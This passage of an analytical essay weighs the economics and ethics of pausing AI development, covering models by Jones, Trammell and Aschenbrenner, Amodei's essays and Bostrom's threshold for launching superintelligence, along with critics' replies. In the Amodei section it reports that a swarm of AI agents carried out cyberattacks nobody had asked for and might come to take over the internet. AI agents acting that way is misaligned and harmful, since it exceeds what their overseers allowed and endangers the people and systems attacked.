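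Houlden then let the planner choose the length of the pause. If the danger shrinks by 10 percent for each year of waiting, a five-year pause lowers the yearly risk from 1 to 0.6 percent, and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27 percent. The original results favoured pauses of these lengths in some cases and no pause when income lost its value quickly. In August 2025 Houlden reported a programming error in this part of the work. The corrected results include worthwhile pauses that were missing from the original table. The error had made pausing look worse than it should, so the published lengths are unreliable.

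These results depend heavily on the discount rate. Background risk works like a discount rate, as Houlden also notes, so Carlsmith's risk of 0.1 percent a year is equivalent to a discount rate of 0.1 percent. The US and UK governments have used rates of 2 and 3.5 percent, which penalise delay 20 to 35 times as heavily. An economist who discounts the future as governments usually do can therefore oppose a long pause without worrying about nuclear war or pandemics.

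### The price of avoiding a 1 percent chance of death

In his second paper on the subject, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones takes the development of AI as given and considers how much people should spend on making it safer. He starts from the value of a statistical life, which economists use to compare safety with money. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US government agencies use a value of about that size.

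Avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is then worth 1 percent of $10 million, or $100,000 per person. That is more than annual US economic output per person, which is about $85,000. Jones reaches this figure without placing any value on future generations.

Jones compares the risk from AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent and gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, mostly by limiting their own activity. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. The pandemic shows that people will make large sacrifices to avoid a risk of this size, but Jones cautions that nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount. In an earlier study, he and two colleagues estimated that Americans would have paid 28 percent of GDP to avoid a slightly higher risk from Covid.

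How much to spend on AI safety depends on what the money achieves. In Jones's main case, AI carries a 1 percent extinction risk over ten years, and half of that risk is removable. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. He concludes that the country should spend 15.8 percent of GDP on safety every year for a decade, and he varies one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Recommended spending, share of GDP each year |
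|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk is 2 percent | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future generations together count twice as much as everyone alive | 29.5% |

Across 10 million simulations with varied inputs, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

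The recommended amounts look too high by Jones's own valuation. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. In his main case, that lowers extinction risk by a third of a percentage point, a reduction worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the paper appears to include ten years of spending in calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year in calculating the cost.

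A smaller version of the conclusion still holds. On the same assumptions about effectiveness, spending 1 percent of GDP a year for ten years is worth the cost if the risk from AI is above roughly 2.5 percent. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put that risk at 5 percent. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find that people should devote substantial resources to reducing the danger, and that in some cases people would rather not develop transformative AI at all.

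The $10 million figure favours a pause only when the lives it might save are weighed against money. A pause that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth $100,000 to each American, so it would be worthwhile even if it cost each of them $50,000 in lost income. But if AI would have saved the lives of 0.3 percent of the population in a given year, a year's delay costs another $30,000 per person. (The true figure could be lower, since Jones's $10 million is for a 40-year-old and most people who die are much older.) When deaths from AI are compared with deaths from waiting, the value of a life cancels out and the calculation is the same as Barnett's.

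The method is also less reliable for large risks. Agencies derive the value of a life from people's choices about small risks, such as those of a hazardous job. Applying that value to a 30 percent chance of death implies that each person would pay $3 million to avoid it, which hardly anyone could afford.

### Whether faster growth is safer

Jones assumes that growth and safety conflict. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that they often do not, because a society that stops growing stays exposed to dangers it already has. In their basic model, the yearly chance of catastrophe depends on the level of technology, A. The total risk is the danger at each level multiplied by the time spent there:

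total risk = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (speed of progress at A) dA

Faster progress means less time at each level of technology, so it lowers the total risk even if the next few levels are more dangerous than the present one. For instance, if a disaster set the world back to 1924, people might be safer for a while, but as technology recovered they would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

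This works only if very advanced technology eventually becomes safe. If the danger never falls towards zero, catastrophe is eventually certain, however fast or slowly technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect safety, using the same γ as Jones's models. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they give up more consumption for safety. Danger first rises with technology and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In their model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1 and a society that spent all its extra income on safety could reduce the danger.

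As Harris explains, David Thorstad objected that an earlier version of the model tied risk to consumption, when technology is the more plausible cause of the worst risks. The newer model ties risk directly to technology, but still assumes that governments will respond sensibly as people get richer.

Speed improves the odds of survival only modestly. With γ at 1.5 and a present danger of 0.1 percent a year, humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent in their simulation. Jumping ten years ahead in all technology at once raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points, because humanity skips ten years of exposure to the present danger. The benefit would vanish if the jump also made the launch of superintelligence about 1.1 percentage points more dangerous. In the example where launch risk falls from 20 to 7 percent over ten years, launching at the start of that period rather than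 at the end would add 13 percentage points of risk.

A reader of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the earlier version, saw the main difficulty. If growth stopped for 1,000 years, the reader expected danger to drop nearly to zero, because nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner now distinguish the risk of living with a technology from the risk of developing it, which they call transition risk. For transition risk, suppose the yearly danger is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. The danger of passing through a given stage is then proportional to

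speed^(ζ−1)

In Jones's models, ζ is 1, so doubling the speed doubles the yearly danger but halves the time, and the total danger stays the same. Going faster raises the total if ζ is above 1 and lowers it if ζ is below 1. A complete and permanent halt is safest, since humanity never reaches the later stages.

Superintelligence fits transition risk much better than it fits the basic model, because the main danger comes from building it. It also gives a reason to think ζ is above 1, since safety research takes time and faster development leaves less time between one generation of AI and the next. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that good policy can make faster progress safe at higher values of ζ, if people respond to it with stricter precautions. But their formula assumes that one precaution can reduce the danger of many experiments at once. This is true of monitoring sewage for new viruses,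 but not of safety equipment that every laboratory must buy.

A December 2025 revision keeps the distinction. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that faster growth increases transition risk if danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. In that case, growth above a certain speed may add to total risk. The newsletter essay *AI acceleration* draws on the revision to argue that faster AI development may be safer. The model supports that conclusion for technology as a whole but not for AI alone, since speeding up one dangerous technology without also speeding up the defences against it can raise total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also write that their results are not an argument against regulating risky technologies, because much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from bringing strict regulation sooner.

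All these calculations describe what a single planner would choose, but competing companies and countries decide how fast to develop AI. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the danger also depends on market structure, limited resources and the institutions that shape how developers balance speed against safety. A company that can win the market by launching first would gain most of the profit but bear only a small share of the risk, so it may launch well before Jones's planner would.

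## Dario Amodei's essays and the medical benefits forgone

A 25 to 30 percent risk of extinction is acceptable in Jones's models mainly because Jones assumes that AI would halve death rates. Jones does not estimate how soon that could happen. The best-known estimate of AI's effect on medicine comes from Dario Amodei, a former biologist who heads Anthropic. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicts that powerful AI would achieve in 5 to 10 years the progress in biology and medicine that would otherwise take 50 to 100.

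### A century of medicine in a decade

The 5 to 10 years begin when there is an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of simultaneous copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei thought this could happen as early as 2026. If so, the medical advances would be complete between 2031 and 2036. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still expects roughly those dates, writing that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years.

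Amodei bases this forecast on his view that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. His examples include gene editing with CRISPR, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. He believes such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers. A small number of scientists make most of them, often more than one each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s that bacteria use CRISPR to defend themselves, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool for editing genes. And because many discoveries do not depend on one another, AI could pursue them at the same time.

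These examples probably make discovery look easier than it is. CRISPR seems overdue in hindsight, but researchers in the 1980s had many other leads, and only slow experiments could have shown which ones were worthless. Amodei calls the tenfold figure a guess and says his list of medical forecasts follows no rigorous method.

Some of those forecasts exceed what a century of progress at the present pace would bring. Amodei thinks AI could cut cancer cases and deaths by 95 percent or more, and notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year for decades. At that pace they would fall by 64 percent in 50 years and 87 percent in 100, and a 95 percent drop would take almost 150 years. He also expects the human lifespan to double to about 150 years, since life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century. He concedes that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing premature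 deaths, especially among children, and that slowing ageing would require very different treatments.

If Amodei is right that AI would speed up medical progress tenfold, a one-year pause would leave medicine nine years of ordinary progress behind where it would otherwise have been, for as long as the acceleration lasted. Medicine would complete the century's advances about 11 months late.

Amodei's father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50 to roughly 95 percent over the next three or four years, according to Fortune (2025). About 45 percent of patients would therefore have died before the improvement but been cured after it. Amodei told Big Technology that he gets angry when people call him a doomer who wants to slow things down, because he understands what the technology could do. Few diseases become curable so abruptly, so the 2 percent yearly fall in cancer deaths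 is a better guide to what an average year of ordinary research achieves.

### Experiments, trials and access

Amodei rejects the idea that superintelligence would transform medicine almost at once, because cells and animals grow at their own speed, experiments often have to run one after another, and good data are scarce. Laws and people's habits also slow progress. He is therefore very sceptical that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one year. He also rejects the opposite view, that these obstacles would leave AI with little to add. He says the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias have raised this view as a serious concern.

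Clinical trials are the most important obstacle when estimating how many lives a delay would lose. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by only a few months, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit and weigh it against the side effects. Drugs that work very well can get through trials much faster. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines for Covid in nine months, and Amodei thinks it arguably should have taken them about two. He allows roughly a year per drug from start to finish.

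Most drugs take far longer than the Covid vaccines did, commonly about ten years from the first human trial to approval, and roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved. The vaccines were also unusually easy to test, because so many people were catching the disease that a difference between the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups soon appeared. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's might have to wait years for enough participants to develop symptoms, however well the drug worked.

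Trials could delay a treatment for ageing longer than any other medical benefit, even though it would save the most lives. By the estimate mentioned earlier, ageing accounts for more than half of all deaths, but a treatment that slows it could take decades to test. Amodei hopes that researchers will find reliable biological markers of ageing, which would let them see within a few years whether a treatment works. Without them, he admits, scientists might double the human lifespan within the decade and not yet know it.

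Approved treatments then have to reach patients. Amodei guesses that perhaps half the health benefits could spread to even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, and says this would take a huge effort. He is more optimistic about diseases that could be eliminated with a single-dose vaccine or by altering the mosquitoes that carry them, because neither requires treating each patient repeatedly.

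Recent results show more about how AI designs treatments than about how quickly researchers can test them. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins, a task that usually requires specialised biology models. According to a summary of a Nature news report, about 11 percent of the designs bound to their targets in laboratory tests, although specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. That success rate is useful in a laboratory, where researchers can test many designs at once, but a protein that binds to its target may still be toxic or do nothing for patients.

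Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease, has gone further. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's biological target and to design the molecule, and reported getting from target to candidate in about 18 months. It began testing the drug in people around the start of 2022. Early results, from a 12-week trial with 71 patients, appeared in Nature Medicine more than three years later, in June 2025. They were promising, but the trial was too small to show whether the drug prolongs life. Much more capable AI might choose better drugs and so avoid many failed trials, which would probably save more time than quicker paperwork.

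### What slow trials do to the death count

Like the slow rollout of treatments described earlier, a fixed trial period changes when a pause causes deaths more than how many it causes. Suppose again that superintelligence is ready today, that its treatments could prevent 60 percent of deaths, and that a launch has an 80 percent chance of going well. Other medicine would prevent 15 percent of deaths at first and one percentage point more each year. Once the trials end, the treatments reach everyone immediately. With 63 million deaths a year, a five-year pause then has these effects:

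| Years in trials | Deaths caused during the pause | Deaths caused after the pause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 107 million | 0 | 107 million |
| 1 | 85 million | 20 million | 105 million |
| 7 | 0 | 89 million | 89 million |
| 10 | 0 | 82 million | 82 million |

If trials take seven years, launching today would save none of the people who die during the five-year pause, because the treatments would still be in trials. The pause would lead to the deaths of people who die between seven and twelve years from now. The trial period lowers the total number of deaths caused by the pause only because it gives other medicine more time to improve.

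Slow trials therefore do not make a pause harmless. They would reduce the harm much more if existing AI designed more drugs than hospitals and regulators could handle. Trials of those drugs could continue during a pause, and if they delivered half of the gain expected from superintelligence in time, they would halve the number of deaths from the pause. Governments could also shorten trials without superintelligence, which would save lives with or without a pause.

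### From "untenable" to a slower pace

In the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". The essay's reasons all concern rivals. Amodei argues that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company does not build it, others will nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. Amodei sees no way to persuade them to stop, because AI has economic and military value and there is no way to enforce a halt.

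These arguments that a pause would fail also weaken the case that it would cause many deaths. If one company stopped and others built the same AI nearly as fast, cures would arrive only slightly later. A pause could lead to 100 million deaths only if it held back nearly every developer, which Amodei considers impossible.

The January essay did allow for what Amodei called a slight moderation in AI development. He argued that if the United States and its allies denied chips and chipmaking equipment to authoritarian states, they could gain a lead of a few years and use part of it to build AI more carefully. He also thought stronger measures might become necessary if clearer evidence of danger appeared.

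By September he thought it had. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and that were unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He therefore proposed slowing the growth of AI's abilities without halting the training of new models.

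He still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have used the time well. That year's models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, and he compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models, and he believes an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. Greenblatt argued similarly for pausing once AI could do safety research.

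Amodei gives no figures for this trade, but it is easily worthwhile even if only people alive now count. If launching now carries a 10 percent risk and 0.75 percent of people die each year, a two-year delay is worthwhile once it brings the risk below about 8.6 percent, assuming AI would have prevented every death in the meantime. Anyone who expects two years of research to reduce the danger greatly expects a drop larger than 1.4 percentage points.

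In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) nevertheless calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: AI has great benefits, authoritarian states must not build it first, and he believes developers can make it safe. Lost benefits thus became an explicit argument against a pause, though he does not say how many lives would be lost during one or how much safer it would have to make AI to be justified.

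Amodei's own proposals would also delay those benefits. He suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that such a rule would postpone AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. On the assumptions of the trial example, with other medicine still at 15 percent, starting faster medical progress that much later would cause some 7 to 9 million deaths. Amodei evidently accepts a loss of this kind, which Andreessen would call murder. He disagrees with supporters of a pause about how much delay is worth such a loss.

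### How much time safety needs

Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, agrees with much of Amodei's plan but thinks it allows far too little time. He expects that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, longer than the US lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate an international slowdown. If the Chinese government seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as he could without losing the race. His proposal partly answers the argument about rivals, since the initial pause would last only while a deal seemed possible.

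Anthropic's voluntary steps are smaller than the proposed law. The company will try a 14-day waiting period, which Lifland estimates would delay the same white-collar milestone by about four weeks if Anthropic kept it throughout the transition. Delaying one large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days. On those estimates, the steps would sacrifice few medical benefits but also add little time for safety research.

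Amodei's third reason, that developers can build AI safely, matters most, because unsafe AI would not deliver the cures. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this third reason more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers can make the danger much worse and that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence.

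The mathematician Olle Häggström had objected to the January essay for similar reasons. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accuses Amodei of caricaturing worried people as doomers and of dismissing their theory by appealing to his own experience of building AI. Häggström argues that if that experience shows why AI would not seek power, Amodei should share his detailed reasoning. Amodei does give some in the January essay, where he writes that models pick up many humanlike motives from their training and do not pursue a single goal, though he accepts that they could become dangerous in other ways. His argument is a reason to doubt that disaster is inevitable, but it does not show that the risk is small.

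Häggström also thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. The September essay partly meets this objection. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use AI and that slower progress would allow more public debate, but he does not propose that the public could refuse.

### Anthropic's interests and commitments

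Anthropic profits if people believe that AI will soon cure most diseases. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company is preparing to sell shares to the public, claims a potential market of $30 trillion and is winning the AI race. Amodei wrote in 2024 that he had said little about AI's benefits partly because companies that talk about them can sound like propagandists. He and Anthropic's other founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Häggström suspects that glory and ambition motivate Amodei more than money.

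The same interest could shape his support for a slowdown. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A limit that applied to everyone could help the leading company keep its lead, which it would lose by stopping alone. This interest is a good reason to look for estimates from biologists and doctors who do not sell AI, though it does not make the medical forecast wrong.

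In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its earlier commitments to pause unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind. It argued that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of development. Amodei had made much the same argument about rivals a month before. The reasoning is consistent, but the change removed a promise that would have hurt Anthropic most in the situation where a pause might be needed.

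Critics raised this decision again in November, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it. More than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November, according to the organisers. Early signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

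In his essay of 30 November, Amodei says he believes that Anthropic can push its rivals towards safer practices, and can do so most effectively as the leading company, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He adds that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". He does not say what evidence would lead the company to that conclusion. The promise is also hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind the February decision, because less careful rivals would remain if Anthropic stopped.

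## Nick Bostrom's comparison of building superintelligence now or never

Amodei counts lost benefits as a reason not to pause AI, but he does not say how much danger they would justify. Bostrom opens his February 2026 paper by calculating such a limit for a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never building it. On his assumptions, launching gives people alive today longer lives on average unless the chance that it kills everyone is at least 97 percent.

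### The surgery analogy

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that gradually rises. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but success would bring many more years in better health. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which people who warn about AI sometimes use. He objects that the roulette comparison treats not building superintelligence as safe, when people would still die of disease and old age.

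The patient's decision depends on how much risk they tolerate, how much they value distant years and whether a more skilful surgeon might become available. Bostrom addresses the last point in later models, in which people can postpone the launch. The example makes surgery look urgent because this patient has only months to live. The average person has about 40 years left, and a patient with that long to live would rarely accept a very dangerous operation today if it might be much safer in ten years.

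Another difference, one reader of the paper pointed out, is that failed surgery kills only the patient, whereas a failed launch of superintelligence would kill everyone and prevent all later generations from existing.

### "If nobody builds it, everyone dies"

Yudkowsky and Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since most people who ever lived are already dead and the rest will die within decades.

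Of the two slogans, Yudkowsky and Soares's means that everyone dies at about the same time and nobody comes after them, while Bostrom's means that people die one by one as others are born. The difference is irrelevant only if one counts just the years of life that existing people lose.

The reversal is also an argument against a permanent ban, which Yudkowsky and Soares do not seem to want. Most people now over 60 would die before a 30-year pause ended, but most of today's children would live to see it end. The online writer wolajacy uses nearly the same slogan against a pause of any length in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (2026). The essay argues that heavy investment drives most of AI's present progress, that a pause would break this momentum, and that restarting would be difficult. But it also predicts that computing will keep getting cheaper, which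 suggests a long delay more than a permanent end.

### Which considerations count

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. He also limits himself to what he calls mundane considerations, meaning those that most educated people would not find outlandish. He therefore leaves out the moral status of digital minds, so Barnett's question of whether AI successors could replace a human future is outside his analysis.

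Bostrom left the impersonal analysis for later. In a note above the copy he posted on the forum LessWrong, he writes that this analysis "might never get done" and that finding the best date overall would require it.

### Where 40 and 1,400 years come from

The model uses two numbers, the average remaining life of people alive today without superintelligence and with it. Bostrom estimates the first by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from world life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding the result to 40 years. This is probably a little low, because people who have reached 30 have survived childhood and can expect to live past 73. Using 45 years instead would lower the threshold only from 97.1 to 96.8 percent.

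For the second number, Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties. In rich countries, between 0.05 and 0.08 percent of such people die each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. If the rate stayed at 0.07 percent for life, people would live on average for another

1 ÷ 0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years

Half of them would die within about 970 years, and a few would live for many thousands.

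Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents, infections and suicides. One reader called the number arbitrary and suggested a million or a billion years would have been just as reasonable. Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of AI risk. A larger number would barely raise the threshold, which is already close to 100 percent, but a much smaller one would lower it substantially.

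Neither number includes the chance of a catastrophe unrelated to AI, such as an asteroid strike, a pandemic or a nuclear war. Adding Carlsmith's 0.1 percent a year for such risks would reduce the 40 years only to about 38 and a half, so the case for launching in this model comes almost entirely from ordinary deaths.

### Deriving the 97 percent threshold

Let x be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 more years, and never launching gives them 40. Launching is therefore better for life expectancy if

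(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing by 1,400 shows that the chance of success, 1 − x, must be above 1 in 35, or 2.9 percent, so the chance of disaster, x, must be below 97.1 percent.

Bostrom then allows for a change in how good life is. He writes m₀ for the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ for the rate after a successful launch, with q₀ and q₁ for the quality of a year of life before and after. If these rates stay constant, a person's average remaining life is 1/m, so never launching is worth q₀/m₀ and launching is worth (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. Launching is better if

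x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

Bostrom applies this formula to a success that gives people 1,400 years and to one that adds only 20 years to the original 40. The table adds a case in which superintelligence does not lengthen life and one in which people live to about 150, as Amodei expects, which would leave the average person with about 120 years.

| Average remaining life after success | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
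|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years (no gain) | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 120 years | 66.7% | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

Even 20 extra years would justify a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. Doubling the quality of life would justify a one-in-two chance without any extra years. A doubling would be an enormous improvement for someone already comfortable. In Jones's model with γ at 2, even infinite income would raise an average American's wellbeing by only a sixth. People who are poor or in constant pain might gain much more.

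### What the threshold leaves out

A launch with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone easily passes this test, but waiting could still be better. Suppose ten years of research would cut the risk to 10 percent. If people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5 percent die each year, so about 22 percent would die during the wait. People alive today would then have a 70 percent chance of surviving to benefit, compared with 50 percent if the launch happened now. Passing the test can therefore count against a permanent ban, but it doesn't establish that a pause is a mistake.

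In the model, 1,400 years of life are also worth exactly 35 times as much as 40. People who followed it at a risk of 97 percent would give up the rest of their lives for a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept even a coin toss between immediate death and twice as many years. If a life had to be four times as long to be worth twice as much, the highest acceptable risk would be 83 percent. If each year were instead worth 3 percent less than the one before, which is Bostrom's middle discount rate, 1,400 years would be worth less than twice as much as 40, and the highest acceptable risk would be 44 percent.

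The comparison also assumes that everyone would receive the treatments. If only 3,000 billionaires did, as one reader imagined, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours, and launching would be worthwhile only at a risk below about 0.001 percent. With less extreme inequality, the threshold is 94 percent if half of humanity benefits, 77 percent if a tenth does and 25 percent if one person in a hundred does. These figures average over everyone, but people who would not receive the treatments have no reason to accept any of the risk.

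The case for launching superintelligence would be weaker if people could live longer without it. Several readers complained that Bostrom gives no probability for this, and one thought people should preserve their brains and wait. If preservation gave everyone a 10 percent chance of being revived and living another 1,400 years, the threshold would drop to 87 percent. Bostrom replied that existing methods may already preserve brains well enough, but that hardly anyone uses them and the social obstacles seem formidable. He had more hope for medicines that slow ageing. He thought that if people became safe both individually and collectively, even the person-affecting view would favour much slower and more cautious AI development.

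Bostrom's x is the chance that AI kills everyone, which could be lower than the chance that developers lose control of it. He argues that it might be rational to launch even a superintelligence that was certain to have the wrong goals, because such a system might not kill everyone. But this assumes that the survivors would have long, good lives. One reader feared that they might face something worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controlled the AI. Bostrom's formula leaves this out because it gives every year of life a positive value. If half of all failures left people with 1,400 years of life as bad as the years after a success would be good, the threshold would fall from 97 to 65 percent.

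### Consent

Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions the consent of the people he would put at risk, and considers this shockingly elitist. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, so he would settle for a solid majority.

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit made a related objection on the forum, arguing that Bostrom's version of the surgery analogy ignores the patient's wishes and lets a utilitarian planner decide when to operate. Bostrom answered that the patient would presumably have the final say, and that studying the trade-offs can help whoever makes the choice. He added that the real decision about AI will probably come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so the practical question is how people can influence them.

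This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not settle who may act on it. All eight billion patients would undergo the same operation, including those who had refused it, and their interests differ. If success added 20 years to every life, someone with 10 years left would expect to gain at any risk of death below 67 percent, but someone with 60 years left would expect to gain only if the risk were below 25 percent.

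Häggström also thinks most people, if asked, would reject even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Some might not believe such long lives are possible, and others might not want them. Another reader asked how the trade-off would look to someone who places no value on living longer. In the first row of the table, which covers this case, such a person should accept AI risk only if superintelligence would make life better.

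### Children and the survival of humanity

Kulveit also argued that ordinary people want things that a count of good years leaves out. They want their children to be happy, they do not want the world to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand.

Bostrom replied to each point. He had discussed children in the paper, reasoning that older people may want to delay the launch for their grandchildren's sake while younger people may want to hurry it for their parents' sake, and that these preferences roughly cancel out. He thought AI could help people understand the world by explaining it better, and noted that most technology is already a mystery to most of its users. He wrote that the wish for humanity to survive belonged in the analysis he had "lamely" set aside.

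The last reply is the least convincing. A calculation about existing people could include their wish that humanity outlast them. Oliver Habryka made this point in the same discussion. He compared Bostrom's starting point to that of a sociopath who will kill anyone to avoid dying, and warned that earlier generations would have staked everything on tiny chances of immortality if they had reasoned this way.

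Bostrom answered that he was not claiming the person-affecting view was correct. He thought it might deserve a place in a "moral parliament", in which a person who is unsure about ethics gives several theories a vote. Another participant in the discussion defended his use of it, saying the reasoning was worth examining because people often use it to justify building AI.

Adding concern for humanity to the model changes the threshold less than one might expect. Suppose a person cares about humanity's survival as much as about V additional years of their own life, and that humanity would survive without superintelligence. Launching is then better if

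x < 1,360 ÷ (1,400 + V)

If V is 40, so that humanity's survival matters as much as the person's own remaining life, the threshold falls only from 97 to 94 percent. V would have to be about 12,000 to lower it to 10 percent. But these results depend on treating 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40. With a 3 percent discount rate, valuing humanity's survival as much as one's own remaining life lowers the threshold from 44 to 28 percent.

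### A calculation that could pass for advice

Kulveit predicted that people would quote Bostrom's paper as a general case for speeding up AI and, when challenged, retreat to its narrow calculation. Häggström suspects Bostrom of leaving himself the same retreat, and calls the decision to set aside future generations "a kind of deniability clause". He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first, and the thought of policymakers reading it gives him nightmares.

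Bostrom conceded that Kulveit's prediction was plausible. He said the same was true of much of his other writing. He added that he had no special talent for staying on message, and that trying much harder would probably destroy whatever value his work had. Another participant replied that he knew plenty of people who would have helped him with the wording.

Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. He also states in the abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced in February, that the paper takes a person-affecting view. But in the same abstract he describes high probabilities of catastrophe as "often worth accepting". He begins the conclusion by restating the person-affecting perspective, but does not qualify the sentence in which he calls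 surgery "the appropriate analogy". Habryka objected to sentences like these, which he thought turned a conditional result into a general recommendation.

A critic wrote that Bostrom's model makes a 97 percent risk acceptable, and Bostrom answered that saying so would be highly misleading. The model shows only that, if its assumptions hold, building superintelligence raises life expectancy at any risk below 97 percent. His later models include more factors.

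### Killing most people to lengthen a few lives

The same critic noticed a footnote in which Bostrom lets x stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The model therefore gives the same score to two plans. The first has a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. The second is certain to kill 97 percent of people, about 8 billion, and gives the remaining 250 million an average of 1,400 more years. The critic expected almost everyone to find the second plan horrifying. But anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the first, because the survivors could have descendants.

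Bostrom gave two reasons to treat the plans differently. Killing a random part of the population may be worse than allowing technological progress to continue, even if the consequences are equally bad. Killing people at random would also leave people with extremely unequal lives, which matters to those who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

The first reason supports a government that decides not to ban AI better than it supports a company that launches it, because launching is itself an act. The second reason explains why some people might object more to the lottery, but it favours the gamble only because everyone would die together. The critic admitted overlooking the point about equality but did not think it was enough to defend the model.

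The objection also applies at much lower risks. If success adds only 20 years, killing just under a third of humanity, some 2.7 billion people, counts as a gain in the model when it lets the others live an average of 60 more years instead of 40. This is because the model adds up years of life without regard to who gains or loses them. The same objection applies to Jones's models, which treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people.

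### Does the paper contradict Bostrom's 2003 result?

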